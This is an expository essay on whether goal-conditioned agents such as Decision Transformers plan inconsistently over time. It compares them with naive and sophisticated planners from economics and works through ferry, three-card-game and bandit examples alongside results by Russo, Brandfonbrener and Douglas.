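# Time-inconsistent preferences in agents built by conditioning sequence models on goals

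## Goal-conditioned agents and time-inconsistent planners

To build a goal-conditioned agent, developers train a model on records of behaviour and specify the outcome they want. At each step, the model predicts which action would come next in a record that ended with that outcome. The agent takes that action, observes the result and repeats the procedure. A time-inconsistent planner, an older concept from economics, is someone who chooses the best available plan but later predictably departs from it, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. The question is whether goal-conditioned agents plan in the same way.

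Suppose a program learns from records of two hundred drivers heading to a harbour to catch a noon ferry. A hundred took the inland road, which crosses a drawbridge. Fifty of them happened to find the bridge up and missed the ferry, while the other fifty caught it. The other hundred took the coast road, which has a fork where the left branch leads away from the harbour. Ninety turned left and missed the ferry, and ten turned right and caught it. The program chooses each action by predicting what a driver who caught the ferry would have done. Fifty of the sixty drivers who caught it took the inland road, so the program takes that road five times in six, and then catches the ferry only if the bridge is down. If it took the coast road, it would always turn right at the fork, because every driver who caught the ferry from there had turned right. The program therefore catches the ferry about 58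 percent of the time, although it would catch it every time if it always chose the coast road.

The program's goal of reaching the ferry never changes. But when it first chooses a route, it wrongly evaluates the coast road as if a typical driver, rather than the program itself, would be choosing at the fork.

### From prediction to action

Such an agent contains a sequence model, a model trained to predict the next item in a sequence, here one of observations, actions and rewards. A reward is a number that scores a single step. A trajectory is one complete record of these items. Its return is the sum of its rewards, and its return-to-go is the sum of the rewards from the present step on. The behaviour policy, π0, is the rule that produced the actions in the records. It is often a mixture of many agents' rules. In the ferry case, it combines the habits of two hundred drivers. The goal-conditioned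 policy, π+, takes each action with the probability that action has in the data, given the history so far and the desired outcome.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, a program normally learns to predict how much reward each choice will bring and uses those predictions to find rewarding actions. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) instead makes the reward an input. In its method, Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, the network receives a command of the form "get so much reward within so much time" and outputs a probability for each action. The training examples come from the program's own past. For any two moments in its history, the program takes the reward it collected between them and the time elapsed, treats these as if they had been the command, and trains the network to reproduce the action it took at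 the earlier moment. A run of a thousand steps yields about half a million such examples.

The network learns a set of conditional probabilities. Schmidhuber's example is a video game in which two equally long paths lead around an obstacle. The network learns to go left at the fork half the time and, after the fork, where only one fast way remains, to move forward with high probability. In use, the operator can ask for more reward than the program has ever achieved, such as twice its best total so far, and rely on the network to generalise. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) summarises this step as setting the reward input to its maximum.

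The condition can also be a state to reach. In *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) observed that every trajectory demonstrates how to reach the state where it ended. A robot arm that was meant to push a block to the edge of a table but left it in the middle has shown how to push a block to the middle. Their method, goal-conditioned supervised learning, runs the current policy towards some goal, relabels the resulting trajectory with the states it reached, trains the policy to imitate the trajectory's actions given those states as goals, and repeats. The objective is to be at the goal when time runs out, so it does not favour a short, risky path over a long, safe one.

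Ghosh and colleagues proved that if actions have fixed results and the data-collecting policy gives every action some chance, the policy that best fits the relabelled data reaches its goals as reliably as any policy can. This guarantee does not cover the ferry case, because what the drawbridge does depends on chance. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) tries to fix another weakness in the method. When a trajectory misses its original goal, the training treats it only as a success at reaching a different goal and never counts the miss as evidence against the actions that led to it.

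The best-known design in this family is the Decision Transformer. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained the neural-network architecture behind the GPT language models on trajectories written as a repeating pattern of return-to-go, state, action. They used the return-to-go instead of the individual rewards so that each action would depend on the reward still to come.

The paper's smallest example is a walk across a network of nodes towards a goal node, with a reward of −1 for each step spent away from the goal and 0 at the goal. The training data are random walks, with no expert demonstrations. The operator sets a target return, say −3. Given that target and the starting node, the model predicts the move that tended to come next in the random walks when a walker at that node went on to collect exactly −3. The program makes the move and receives a new node and a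 reward of −1. It subtracts the reward from the target, −3 − (−1) = −2, and adds the move, the new target and the new node to the sequence. The model then predicts the move of a walker who went on from the new node to collect −2. In the experiment, the model also generated the targets, with a built-in bias towards the highest return possible from each node, and the resulting paths were optimal.

The method did well on harder problems, though unevenly. Chen and colleagues trained the Decision Transformer on 1 percent of a large dataset of Atari play and compared it with Conservative Q-Learning, a strong conventional method. The Decision Transformer was ahead or nearly level on three of the four games. On the fourth, Qbert, it scored 15 and Conservative Q-Learning scored 104, on a scale where a professional gamer scores 100. They also tried plain imitation of only the best part of the data,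 such as the top 10 or 25 percent by return, and on most tasks the Decision Transformer did about as well as the best of these imitators. So a conditioned model behaves much like someone who copies the people who succeeded, and in the ferry example most of the drivers who succeeded came by the inland road.

Prompting a language model with a goal is a looser form of goal conditioning. Chen and colleagues describe the target return as "acting as a prompt for generation", and a user who asks a language model for a program that passes its tests is also conditioning a predictor on an outcome. But the user's request is a phrase that doesn't correspond to a recorded return, and developers have usually trained the model further, so its next-word probabilities no longer match those of the original data.

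### Planners who do not carry out their plans

The economic side of the question goes back to Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Strotz imagined a consumer who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time in the way that looks best when he makes the plan. If he is free to reconsider later, he generally will not keep to the plan, even if all his original expectations about his desires and means have come true.

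The consumer's best plan can change over time because he weights each date by how far away it is. At date τ he maximises the sum, over all dates t, of λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t], where C(t) is what he consumes at date t, u is the satisfaction it gives him at that date, and λ is the weight. Strotz gives the example of champagne on September 26. If the day matters because it is the consumer's birthday, its weight stays the same as September approaches, but if its weight depends on its being months away, that weight changes as the months pass, and the best plan can change with it.

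Only λ(t) = kᵗ, which discounts at a constant rate, avoids this. The consumer then gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative weight in 1957 as he did in 1956, so he keeps to his earlier plan. People do not seem to discount this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes psychological research in which humans and other animals prefer a large late reward to a small early one while both are distant, but switch when the small one is near.

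None of this applies directly to the agents described above. Ordinary reinforcement learning discounts at a constant rate, which meets Strotz's condition for consistency. Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning and the Decision Transformer need no discounting, which Schmidhuber and Chen et al. both consider an advantage. If these agents are inconsistent, the cause must be something other than discounting.

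*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) uses a simplified form of the human pattern, in which present outcomes count in full and every later outcome is multiplied by the same fraction β. Suppose β = ½ and a task requires effort valued at −6 on day 1 and brings a benefit valued at +10 on day 2. On day 0 both are in the future, so the task is worth −3 + 5 = +2. On day 1 the effort is immediate, so the task is worth −6 + 5 = −1. The planner therefore intends on day 0 to do the task but no longer wants to when day 1 arrives, even though the task is the same and she has learned nothing new.

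Economists distinguish three kinds of planner who might face this task. A precommitted planner can bind herself to a whole plan on day 0, so she does the task. A naive planner also decides on day 0 to do it, and expects to follow through because she assumes she will see things the same way on day 1, but when day 1 comes she drops it. If the task needs tools that cost 1 on day 0, she buys them expecting a net gain of 1 and ends up with a net loss of 1. A sophisticated planner correctly predicts what her later selves will do and chooses her best response. She sees on day 0 that she will refuse the task on day 1, so she values it at 0 and doesn't buy the tools.

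Strotz described all three kinds of behaviour. The words "naive" and "sophisticated" apparently come from a 1968 article by the economist Robert Pollak, according to Tyson (2007) in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*. Tyson adds that Strotz's solution for the sophisticated planner soon proved defective, and that economists trying to repair it came to treat the planner's successive selves as players in a game. Lesmana and Pun (2021) applied this approach to reinforcement learning in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*. They treat a sophisticated plan as an equilibrium in which no self, at any date, gains by departing from its part.

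The sophisticated planner can also use a commitment device, an arrangement made now that removes or penalises options of a later self. Suppose that on day 0 she gives a friend the right to collect 2 from her on day 1 if she hasn't done the task by then. On day 1 she compares −1 for doing the task with −2 for skipping it, so she does it and never pays the forfeit. Valued from day 0, the arrangement raises the outcome from 0 to +2, so she would give up to 2 on day 0 to have it in place. The forfeit has to exceed 1, or skipping the task and paying would look at least as good on day 1. A forfeit of 2 also has to fall due on day 1, because if it were payable on day 2 it would count for only 1 when she decides, leaving her indifferent.

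A naive planner would pay nothing for this arrangement, since she already expects to do the task. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore read the demand for Christmas clubs (savings accounts that stay locked until December) and alcohol clinics as evidence that people are at least partly sophisticated. Tyson is more doubtful about retirement plans, another common example, because they may simply be a way for employers and governments to steer people who did not ask for it. Strotz's explanation for why people do not bind themselves more often was that someone unsure of future tastes and opportunities will also pay to keep options open. Some philosophers think such devices are unnecessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that adopting a plan can itself make it rational to carry the plan out, even when the planner's preferences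 at the time favour something else.

Foresight improves on naivety in some problems but not in others, as O'Donoghue and Rabin's two cinema examples show. In both, the films on four successive Saturdays are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, and β is ½.

In one example, a planner must skip one of four Saturday films, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 in that order, to write a report. Someone without present bias skips the first. A planner with present bias gives future losses half weight. If she is naive, she compares losing 3 now with losing 5 next week, which counts as 2.5, and puts the report off. She reasons the same way on the next two Saturdays and has to miss the best film. A sophisticated planner works backwards. She sees that she would delay on the third Saturday, because losing 8 immediately outweighs losing 13 a week later, which counts as 6.5. If she hasn't written the report by the end of the second Saturday,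 she will therefore miss the film worth 13, so she writes it that day and misses the film worth 5.

In the other example the planner has a coupon for a single film, and foresight hurts her. The naive planner skips the first two films because she believes she will wait for the last one, but on the third Saturday she gives in and sees the film worth 8. The sophisticated planner knows she would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second she would take the film worth 5, since half of 8 is only 4. She foresees this too, so she uses the coupon on the first Saturday to see the film worth 3.

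Naivety need not last, either. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, modelled a planner, such as a gambler, who repeatedly faces the same decision about when to stop. After each round, she forecasts that she will behave as she did in that round, and chooses her best action given that forecast. In a problem with T periods, she acts exactly like the sophisticated planner after at most T − 1 rounds, because her forecast improves while her preferences stay the same.

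### A changed aim and a wrong forecast

An early choice can fit badly with later ones for two reasons. The later self may want something different from what the earlier self wanted, or it may want the same thing but act differently than the earlier self predicted. These are easy to confuse because the naive planner in economics both changes its preferences and mispredicts its later choices.

The naive planner's aim changes: on day 0 she gives the task's cost and reward equal weight, and on day 1 she gives the cost twice as much weight. She also fails to foresee this change. The standard model ties her wrong forecast to her changing aim. O'Donoghue and Rabin define a naive person as one who believes that her future selves will have her present preferences. When β is 1, that belief is true, so the naive and sophisticated planners are identical. Lesmana and Pun likewise trace time inconsistency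 to the planner's criterion, and they identify two sources. One is a reward that depends on the date or state from which the planner evaluates it. The other is a criterion that depends nonlinearly on an expected outcome, such as one that penalises variance. These models do not include a planner whose aim stays the same but who mispredicts her own later conduct.

The ferry program is such a planner. Its goal is the same at the junction and at the fork, but it makes its first choice using a forecast that describes a different agent. Its error is the opposite of the naive planner's. She expects to be more diligent later than she will be, whereas the program underestimates how well it will choose later and so avoids a road on which it would have done well.

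A correct forecast of later behavior solves the program's problem but not the naive planner's. If the planner learns on day 0 how she will behave on day 1, she stops buying tools, but the task still goes undone because her two selves disagree about whether it is worth doing. Only something like the forfeit can settle that disagreement. If the program's first choice takes into account that it will turn right at the fork every time, the coast road becomes the sure way to the ferry, so the program takes it and needs no forfeit.

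## How conditioning on a goal becomes a choice of action

The ferry program chooses each road as often as the successful drivers did. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new information, splits that frequency into two factors: how common an action is in the data and how often it leads to success there.

The history h is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and a is an action it could take next. Q0(h, a) is the chance of reaching the goal if the agent takes a and the behaviour policy π0 chooses every action after that. V0(h) is the average of Q0(h, a) over the possible actions, weighted by how often π0 takes each one at h, so it is the chance of reaching the goal from h if π0 chooses the next action too.

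Now take all the records that begin with h. A share π0(a|h) of them continue with a, and a share Q0(h, a) of those go on to succeed. So π0(a|h) · Q0(h, a) of the records contain both the action and a success, while V0(h) of the records contain a success of any kind. Dividing gives the share of successful records in which a comes next, which is the goal-conditioned policy:

π+(a|h) = π0(a|h) · Q0(h, a) / V0(h)

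At the junction, π0 takes each road half the time. Q0 is 0.5 for the inland road and 0.1 for the coast road, so V0 is 0.3. The formula gives the inland road a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 5/6. At the fork on the coast road, only a tenth of drivers turn right, but all of those who do catch the ferry, so the formula gives turning right a probability of 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 1.

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) derives the formula for agents trained to reach goals. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives the version for returns, in which Q0 becomes the chance of collecting exactly the return the operator asks for. *Learning from Failures* (Sarangi and Sinha, 2026) adds a version for failure, which replaces Q0 with 1 − Q0 and V0 with 1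 − V0. At the junction, this last version gives the coast road a probability of 9/14, because 90 of the 140 drivers who missed the ferry went that way.

### Habit and usefulness

V0 cancels when two actions are compared, so their odds under π+ are their odds under π0 multiplied by the ratio of their Q0 values. An action that is nine times rarer in the data than another must therefore be nine times as likely to succeed for the conditioned agent to choose them equally often. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed such a case. In a version with round numbers, π0 takes a good action 10 percent of the time and a bad one 90 percent of the time. The good action succeeds with probability 0.9 and the bad one with probability 0.1. The conditioned agent takes each half the time and succeeds in 50 percent of its attempts, up from 18 percent in the data but well below the 90 percent it would reach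 by always taking the good action. An action that π0 never takes still has zero probability under π+, however good it is.

*Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (2020) gives habit a similar role in a model of animal planning. In the model, an animal decides how vigorously to act to get a particular reward by combining a goal-directed system, which encodes how reward depends on the action, with a habit system, which encodes how often the animal generally takes that action in that situation.

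The program's forecast goes wrong in the other factor, usefulness, because Q0 assumes that the behaviour policy makes all the later choices. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a three-card game in which the conditioned agent evaluates its first move by how the agents in its training data would continue, not by how it would continue itself.

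In the ferry case, each of the two factors separately lowers the program's chance of catching the ferry. If Q0 rated the coast road by the program's own driving, the rating would be 1 instead of 0.1. The formula would then give that road a probability of 0.5 × 1 / 0.75, or two in three, and the program would catch the ferry 83 percent of the time instead of 58. It would still miss the ferry sometimes because half the drivers went inland, which would lead the program to go inland one time in three even with a perfect forecast of its own driving.

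### When acting step by step carries out the plan

In some problems neither factor worsens the agent's results. Suppose the inland road had a fork instead of a drawbridge, and the fifty inland drivers who missed the ferry had taken the wrong branch. The counts are the same, so the program still goes inland five times in six. But it always catches the ferry, because it takes the correct branch on either road, as every driver who caught the ferry did. It still puts the chance of catching the ferry at 0.5 on the inland road and 0.1 on the other, when the true chance given its own driving is 1 on both, but this error affects only which road it takes.

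This holds whenever actions have fixed results. In that case h and a together determine the next history, h′, and the chance of success after taking a is just the chance of success from h′. In symbols, Q0(h, a) = V0(h′). Each step the agent takes then has probability π0(a|h) · V0(h′) / V0(h). By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and in this product every V0 except the first and last appears once on top and once underneath, so it cancels:

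P(trajectory under π+) = P(trajectory under π0) · V0(end) / V0(start)

The right-hand side is the probability of that trajectory among the successful ones. If the trajectory alone determines whether the goal was reached, V0(end) is 1 for every success and 0 for every failure. The agent then never fails, and it produces each successful trajectory as often as it occurs among the successes in the data. If a lottery after the last action decides the outcome, the agent still produces trajectories as often as they occur among the successes, but it will lose some of the lotteries.

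Being able to bind itself in advance would make no difference to an agent of this kind. A precommitted version that draws one complete successful record at the start and replays it would show the same behaviours, with the same frequencies, as the version that chooses afresh at every step. The agent never makes a plan early and drops it later, which is a strong reason to call conditioning consistent.

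The case matters in practice because text generation has this form. The history is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its result is that the token is added to the text. If a checker gives a fixed verdict on the finished text, as when a program passes or fails its tests, the trajectory also determines success. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, proved the corresponding result for any way of scoring finished texts. If one samples each token in proportion to its base-model probability times the average score of the base model's continuations from there, the finished texts follow the intended distribution.

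The alternative is to let the base model write complete answers and discard those that fail. Both methods yield the same answers with the same frequencies, but *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how much they can differ in the computation they need. Suppose the base model gives two tokens equal probability at each of thirty positions, and only one of the resulting texts passes. Writing complete drafts would take about a billion attempts on average. Choosing token by token, with V0 known exactly, takes about two tries per token.

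### What the result depends on

The cancellation works only if the agent uses the exact conditional probabilities. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that computing V0 exactly, which those probabilities require, is typically intractable for text, so developers train a model to estimate it. Small errors in the estimate can add up over a long text. In one of their examples, the base model picks *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability at every position, and a text succeeds if it contains no *c*. The estimate is perfect except that it is too high by a small fraction ε whenever the latest letter is *a*. With ε at 10 percent, the agent writes *a* 52.4 percent of the time instead of 50. The difference would be hard to notice in a short text, but a text of 10,000 letters would contain about 240 too many *a*'s, nearly five standard deviations above the expected number.

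Every one of those texts still succeeds, because the estimate for c is correctly zero. Errors can lower the success rate when they leave some probability on dead ends. An agent with one chance in a thousand of a fatal token at each step gets through a thousand steps only 37 percent of the time. For deterministic settings such as text, Russo (2026) shows in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that the success rate of the trained model differs from that of the exact one by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the trained model's excess prediction error on successful trajectories, added up over all their steps. A total excess of 0.02 can therefore change the success rate by at most ten percentage points.

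The agent also has to sample from π+ without modifying it. If it always takes the most probable action instead, it no longer reproduces the distribution of successful trajectories. In the deterministic case, this does not make it fail, because every action with positive probability under π+ leaves a way to succeed.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, proved a version of the result that allows some chance events. The agent reaches its goal every time if, given the full history so far, chance events have the same probabilities in records that ended in success as in all records. (An earlier draft used only the latest state instead of the full history, which they corrected.) The drawbridge violates this condition because it was down for half of all inland drivers but for every inland driver who caught the ferry.

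Paster and colleagues also state the converse, that the agent always succeeds only if the condition holds, but this seems too strong. Suppose a coin toss sends each driver either to an easy fork, where half of them turn the correct way, or to a hard one, where a tenth do. Five in six of the successful drivers met the easy fork, so success carries information about the coin toss. But an agent that copies the successful drivers turns the correct way at both forks, so it always succeeds. The agent needs success to be independent of chance in order to reproduce the distribution of successful trajectories. To succeed every time, it only needs chance never to leave it, as a raised drawbridge does, without a way to succeed that π0 sometimes takes.

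Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound how much chance can harm an agent that conditions on a return and subtracts each reward from the target as it collects it. The expected shortfall is at most ε(1/α + 2)H², where H is the number of steps, ε is the chance of an unexpected result at each step, α is the share of records that achieve the requested return, and the reward at each step is at most 1. With ten steps, an unexpected result once per thousand steps, and a tenth of the records achieving the requested return, the expected shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. The bound is close to the true shortfall in some problems.

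Finally, success has to occur in the data. Where V0 is zero the formula divides by zero, and where V0 is tiny the model has almost nothing to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show how severe this problem can be even in a deterministic environment. In their example, each rewarded step gives 1 on the better of two branches and 0.5 on the worse, but π0 takes the rewarding action only a tenth of the time on the better branch and half the time on the worse. To collect a return of k, it has to take that action k times on the better branch, which has probability 0.1ᵏ, or 2k times on the worse, which has probability 0.25ᵏ. The records that reach any return available on both branches therefore come mostly from the worse one, and a model conditioned on that return chooses it. To get the better branch, the operator would have to request a return higher than the worse branch can give, and with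 twenty steps, fewer than one record in ten billion has such a return.

### How much conditioning improves on the data

Because of chance, the ferry program sometimes fails, but it succeeds 58 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the drivers it learned from. Russo proved that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, with or without chance in the environment, and that the size of the gain depends on a quantity he calls action-influence.

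His main theorem connects conditioning with trust-region methods, a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms that search for the most promising change to a policy within a limited distance of the current one. The limit is necessary because the estimates of each action's value assume that the current policy makes the later choices, so they become less reliable as the new policy moves further from the current one.

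Russo's problem has three parts:

- The objective uses the advantage of an action, Q0(h, a) − V0(h), which is how far it beats the average action at that point. It adds up the average advantage of the new policy's actions over the histories that π0 visits.
- The distance is the chi-squared divergence. At each history, one takes the change in each action's probability, squares it, divides by the original probability π0(a|h), and adds up the results. The total counts each history by how often it occurs in successful records.
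- The limit on that distance is the action-influence, I(h), counted over histories in the same way. It is the variance of Q0 over the actions π0 takes, divided by V0(h)².

The solution is π+. The conditioning formula can be rewritten as π+/π0 − 1 = (Q0 − V0)/V0, so conditioning raises or lowers each action's probability by the same percentage by which its value Q0 is above or below the average V0. The objective amounts to a weighted sum of each action's relative change in probability times its relative advantage, and the constraint prevents the squared changes from adding up to more than the squared advantages. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the objective is largest when each change equals the corresponding advantage, as it does under conditioning.

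The theorem shows that conditioning takes the best step of its size, as measured by an objective that contains Q0 and therefore still relies on the wrong forecast of later choices. It does not show that the size is sensible. An engineer using a trust-region method normally chooses the limit on step size, but here the data determine it.

The same algebra shows that, at every history, the new policy's relative advantage, its chi-squared distance from the original policy and the action-influence I are equal. The chance of success from that history rises by at least that fraction. At the ferry junction, the values of Q0 are 0.5 and 0.1, with mean 0.3 and variance 0.04, so I = 0.04 / 0.3² ≈ 0.44. At the coast fork, I is 9 because success depends almost entirely on a turn that few drivers make.

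The gain in the success rate is exactly the sum, over histories, of the probability that the new agent reaches the history, times V0, times I. The junction contributes 1 × 0.3 × 0.44 = 0.133. The fork contributes 1/6 × 0.1 × 9 = 0.15, which is more than half of the gain, even though the program reaches the fork only one time in six. Adding both contributions to the drivers' success rate of 0.30 gives the program's rate of 0.583.

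The guarantee has two limits. It covers only the criterion the agent conditions on, so an operator who uses a stand-in, such as a return above some threshold, may select for luck and do worse on the true objective. It also compares the agent only with π0, which may be a poor baseline when the data come from an agent that pursued several goals. Eysenbach and colleagues split training on such data into two steps. Averaging pools the actions taken for all goals into one π0, and reweighting then applies the conditioning formula. Reweighting can only help, but it may not make up for the harm done by averaging. In their example with two goals, the new policies earned about 13 percent less than those that produced the data.

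Even where the guarantee applies, the gain can be tiny. Russo's example is a two-armed bandit, a single choice between two options that pay off at random. One arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505, and π0 pulls each half the time, for a success rate of 0.5. Conditioning on success changes the probability of pulling the better arm to 0.5 × 0.505 / 0.5 = 0.505, and that of pulling the other to 0.495. The new success rate is 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. Always pulling the better arm would achieve 0.505, so conditioning produces only 1 percent of the possible improvement. The action-influence is (0.005/0.5)² = 0.0001, which is exactly the fraction by which the success rate rises.

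In a bandit problem, the agent has no later choices to make, so its shortfall cannot come from mispredicting its own later actions or from a change in its goal. It comes entirely from habit. An agent can therefore perform far worse than the best policy without any conflict between its earlier and later selves, so poor performance alone is not evidence of time inconsistency.

The chi-squared distance makes conditioning especially slow to take up rare actions. If π0 takes an action with a small probability δ, a fixed chi-squared limit lets the new policy raise it to about √δ, up to a constant factor. Under a Kullback–Leibler limit, a more common measure of distance between policies, the ceiling is about 1/log(1/δ). For an action that π0 takes once in ten thousand times, the ceiling is roughly 1 percent under chi-squared and 11 percent under Kullback–Leibler. Russo sees this slow change as an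 advantage because when conditioning fails, it hardly changes the policy, and a developer can measure the change by comparing the two policies on the successful records, without running the new agent.

Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that repeating the procedure leads in the limit to the best policy that uses only actions π0 supports. Sarangi and Sinha tried to improve a single round by using the failed records that conditioning discards. They added a term to the training objective that pushes the probability of actions from successful records above that of actions from failed ones. In problems with a single decision, like the bandit, this beats plain conditioning whenever the actions that can succeed differ in their success rates, provided the term requires a large enough gap and the training still gives enough weight to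 imitating successes. The advantage is not guaranteed with several decisions in a row, since they constructed a problem in which plain conditioning does better at every setting of the two weights.

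## Underrating one's own later choices

A conditioned agent that makes a series of choices can be wrong about its own later behaviour. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The model predicts how the average agent in its data would continue, but the conditioned agent continues differently, and usually better. The conditioned agent therefore makes its early choices as if a less competent agent were about to take over. A larger model or more data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the prediction is already correct for the agents in the data.

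### The three-card game

Their example is a three-round game in which the player puts down a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds earn a reward of 1. If the first card is a heart, the reward is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, whatever the player does next. Every other sequence earns 0. The best strategy is therefore to play three diamonds. The training data come from players who choose every card at random.

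A random player who opens with a diamond needs two more diamonds, and so wins with probability Q0 = 1/4. One who opens with a heart wins with probability Q0 = 1/2. The random players' overall success rate, V0, is 3/8, so the conditioning formula gives a first diamond a probability of (1/2 × 1/4) / (3/8) = 1/3.

After a first diamond, the agent plays perfectly. Every recorded player who won from there played two more diamonds, so the formula assigns probability 1 to a diamond in both remaining rounds. After a first heart, the remaining cards don't affect the outcome, and the agent plays at random like the recorded players. Overall, it wins 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of its games.

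| Cards played so far | Success the model predicts (V0) | Chance that the agent plays a diamond next | Success the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/8 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| One diamond | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Two diamonds | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| One heart | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The wrong forecast accounts for half of the agent's shortfall. If the model rated opening with a diamond by how the agent itself would play afterward, the rating would be 1 instead of 1/4. The agent would then open with a diamond two times in three and win 5/6 of its games. It would lose the other sixth because it still partly copies the recorded players, half of whom opened with a heart.

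Underrating its own later choices hurts the agent more when the good strategy takes more rounds. In a version with n rounds, where only n diamonds in a row win for certain, the agent opens with a diamond with probability 1/(1 + 2ⁿ⁻²). With ten rounds, it opens with a diamond in one game in 257, although once it had done so it would play the other nine without a mistake. An agent with a correct forecast would still open with a diamond two times in three.

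Adding a small share of experts to the data raises the diamond's rating, but not above the heart's. Suppose a tenth of the players always play three diamonds and the rest play at random. Of those who open with a diamond, 18 percent are experts and 82 percent are random players, so the model rates a first diamond at 0.39, still below the heart's 0.5. The diamond gets the higher rating only if more than a fifth of all players are experts.

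### Measuring the incoherence

Douglas and colleagues define the incoherence of a policy as the total change that conditioning makes to it. At each state s, here a position in the game, they take the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the conditioned and the original policy, and they add up the results:

κ(π0) = Σₛ D_KL(π+(·|s) ‖ π0(·|s))

The divergence is the average of log(π+/π0) over the actions that the conditioned policy takes. In base 2, it is 0 bits where conditioning changes nothing and 1 bit where conditioning makes a 50/50 choice certain. In the three-card game, the first choice contributes 0.08 bits, the second and third choices after diamonds contribute 1 bit each, and the choices after a first heart contribute nothing. The total is 2.08 bits. It excludes the position after a diamond and then a heart, where winning is impossible and the conditioned policy is therefore undefined.

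About 96 percent of this total comes from positions where the agent plays perfectly. That makes some sense, because the agent doesn't account for its improvement in the later rounds when it makes its first choice. But κ doesn't show whether any earlier choice was worse as a result. Suppose after a first heart, a second heart always wins and a second diamond always loses. A first heart is still worth 1/2 to a random player, so the agent still opens with a diamond one time in three. It now wins every game, yet κ rises to 3.08 bits because it makes one more choice with certainty.

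The measure can also be positive when there are no later choices to misjudge. In the earlier example where conditioning raises a good action from 10 percent to 50 percent, κ is 0.74 bits, and all of it reflects a change of habit. If every recorded player opened with a heart, conditioning would change nothing and κ would be 0, but the agent would win only half its games. Douglas and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the original policy to give every action some chance. κ also need not fall as play improves. In their tic-tac-toe experiment, the score of the agent that moved first rose, but its κ ended slightly higher than it began.

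After a first diamond, the model predicts a 25% chance of success, but the agent always succeeds. After a first heart, the prediction is correct. The agent's first choice is distorted because the model underrates only the diamond. If it underrated both cards by the same factor, the factor would cancel in the conditioning formula and the agent would choose as if the forecast were correct.

### The reverse of naivety

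Like the ferry program, the card-playing agent expects its later choices to be worse than they will be. The naive planner in economics makes the opposite error. O'Donoghue and Rabin call the sophisticated planner "correctly pessimistic" about her future behaviour, whereas the card-playing agent's pessimism is mistaken.

A human planner can have the same defect as the agent. Suppose she holds the cinema coupon, which is good for one of four films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 on successive Saturdays. She has no present bias but believes that her later selves will have it, with β at ½. On the first Saturday she expects to give in a week later and see the film worth 5. When the second Saturday comes, she feels no such temptation and waits, now expecting to give in on the third. She waits again on the third Saturday and so sees the film worth 13, the best of the four, despite her pessimism. But if a friend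 had offered her something worth 6 for the coupon on the first Saturday, she would have accepted, because she expected only 5 from keeping it. The friend's offer has the same role as the first heart in the card game.

Economists have studied people who underrate themselves in this way. *Learning Self-Control* (Ali, 2011) divides a person into a Planner, whose preferences are consistent over time, and a Doer, who may give in to temptation. Each day the Planner either commits to an activity, such as exercise, or leaves the decision to the Doer, who knows that day's cost. Suppose the activity is worth 0.8 and its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Committing yields 0.3 a day on average. A Doer with perfect self-control acts whenever the cost is below 0.8, which yields 0.32. A weak Doer who acts only when the cost is below 0.4 yields 0.24. A Planner who mistakes a Doer with perfect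 self-control for a weak one therefore commits and loses 0.02 a day on average.

Ali shows that a Planner can underrate the Doer forever but can't overrate it forever. A Planner who overrates the Doer leaves decisions open, sees the Doer give in, and eventually learns. One who underrates the Doer enough to commit every day never sees what the Doer would have done. Similarly, when the card-playing agent opens with a heart, it gets no evidence of how it would have played after a diamond. But it still opens with a diamond in a third of its games, and training it on the records of those games would give it that evidence.

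Other work in economics separates wrong beliefs from changing preferences. In a discussion paper on procrastination, Breig, Gibson and Shrader consider people who put off work because they overestimate how much free time they will have later. Information about their own past choices should change such people's behaviour. In the experiment, responses to this information ruled out present bias as the only cause of dynamic inconsistency and were consistent with excessive optimism. A belief about future demands on a person's time is not quite a belief about her future conduct. But the same test applies to a planner whose only fault is a wrong forecast of herself, because her own record contains the information she needs to correct it.

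### A forecast that keeps rising

The agent's mistake shows in the model's predicted probability of success, which rises from 1/4 after the first diamond to 1/2 after the second and 1 after the third. The only events in between are the agent's own moves, which anyone who knew its policy could have foreseen.

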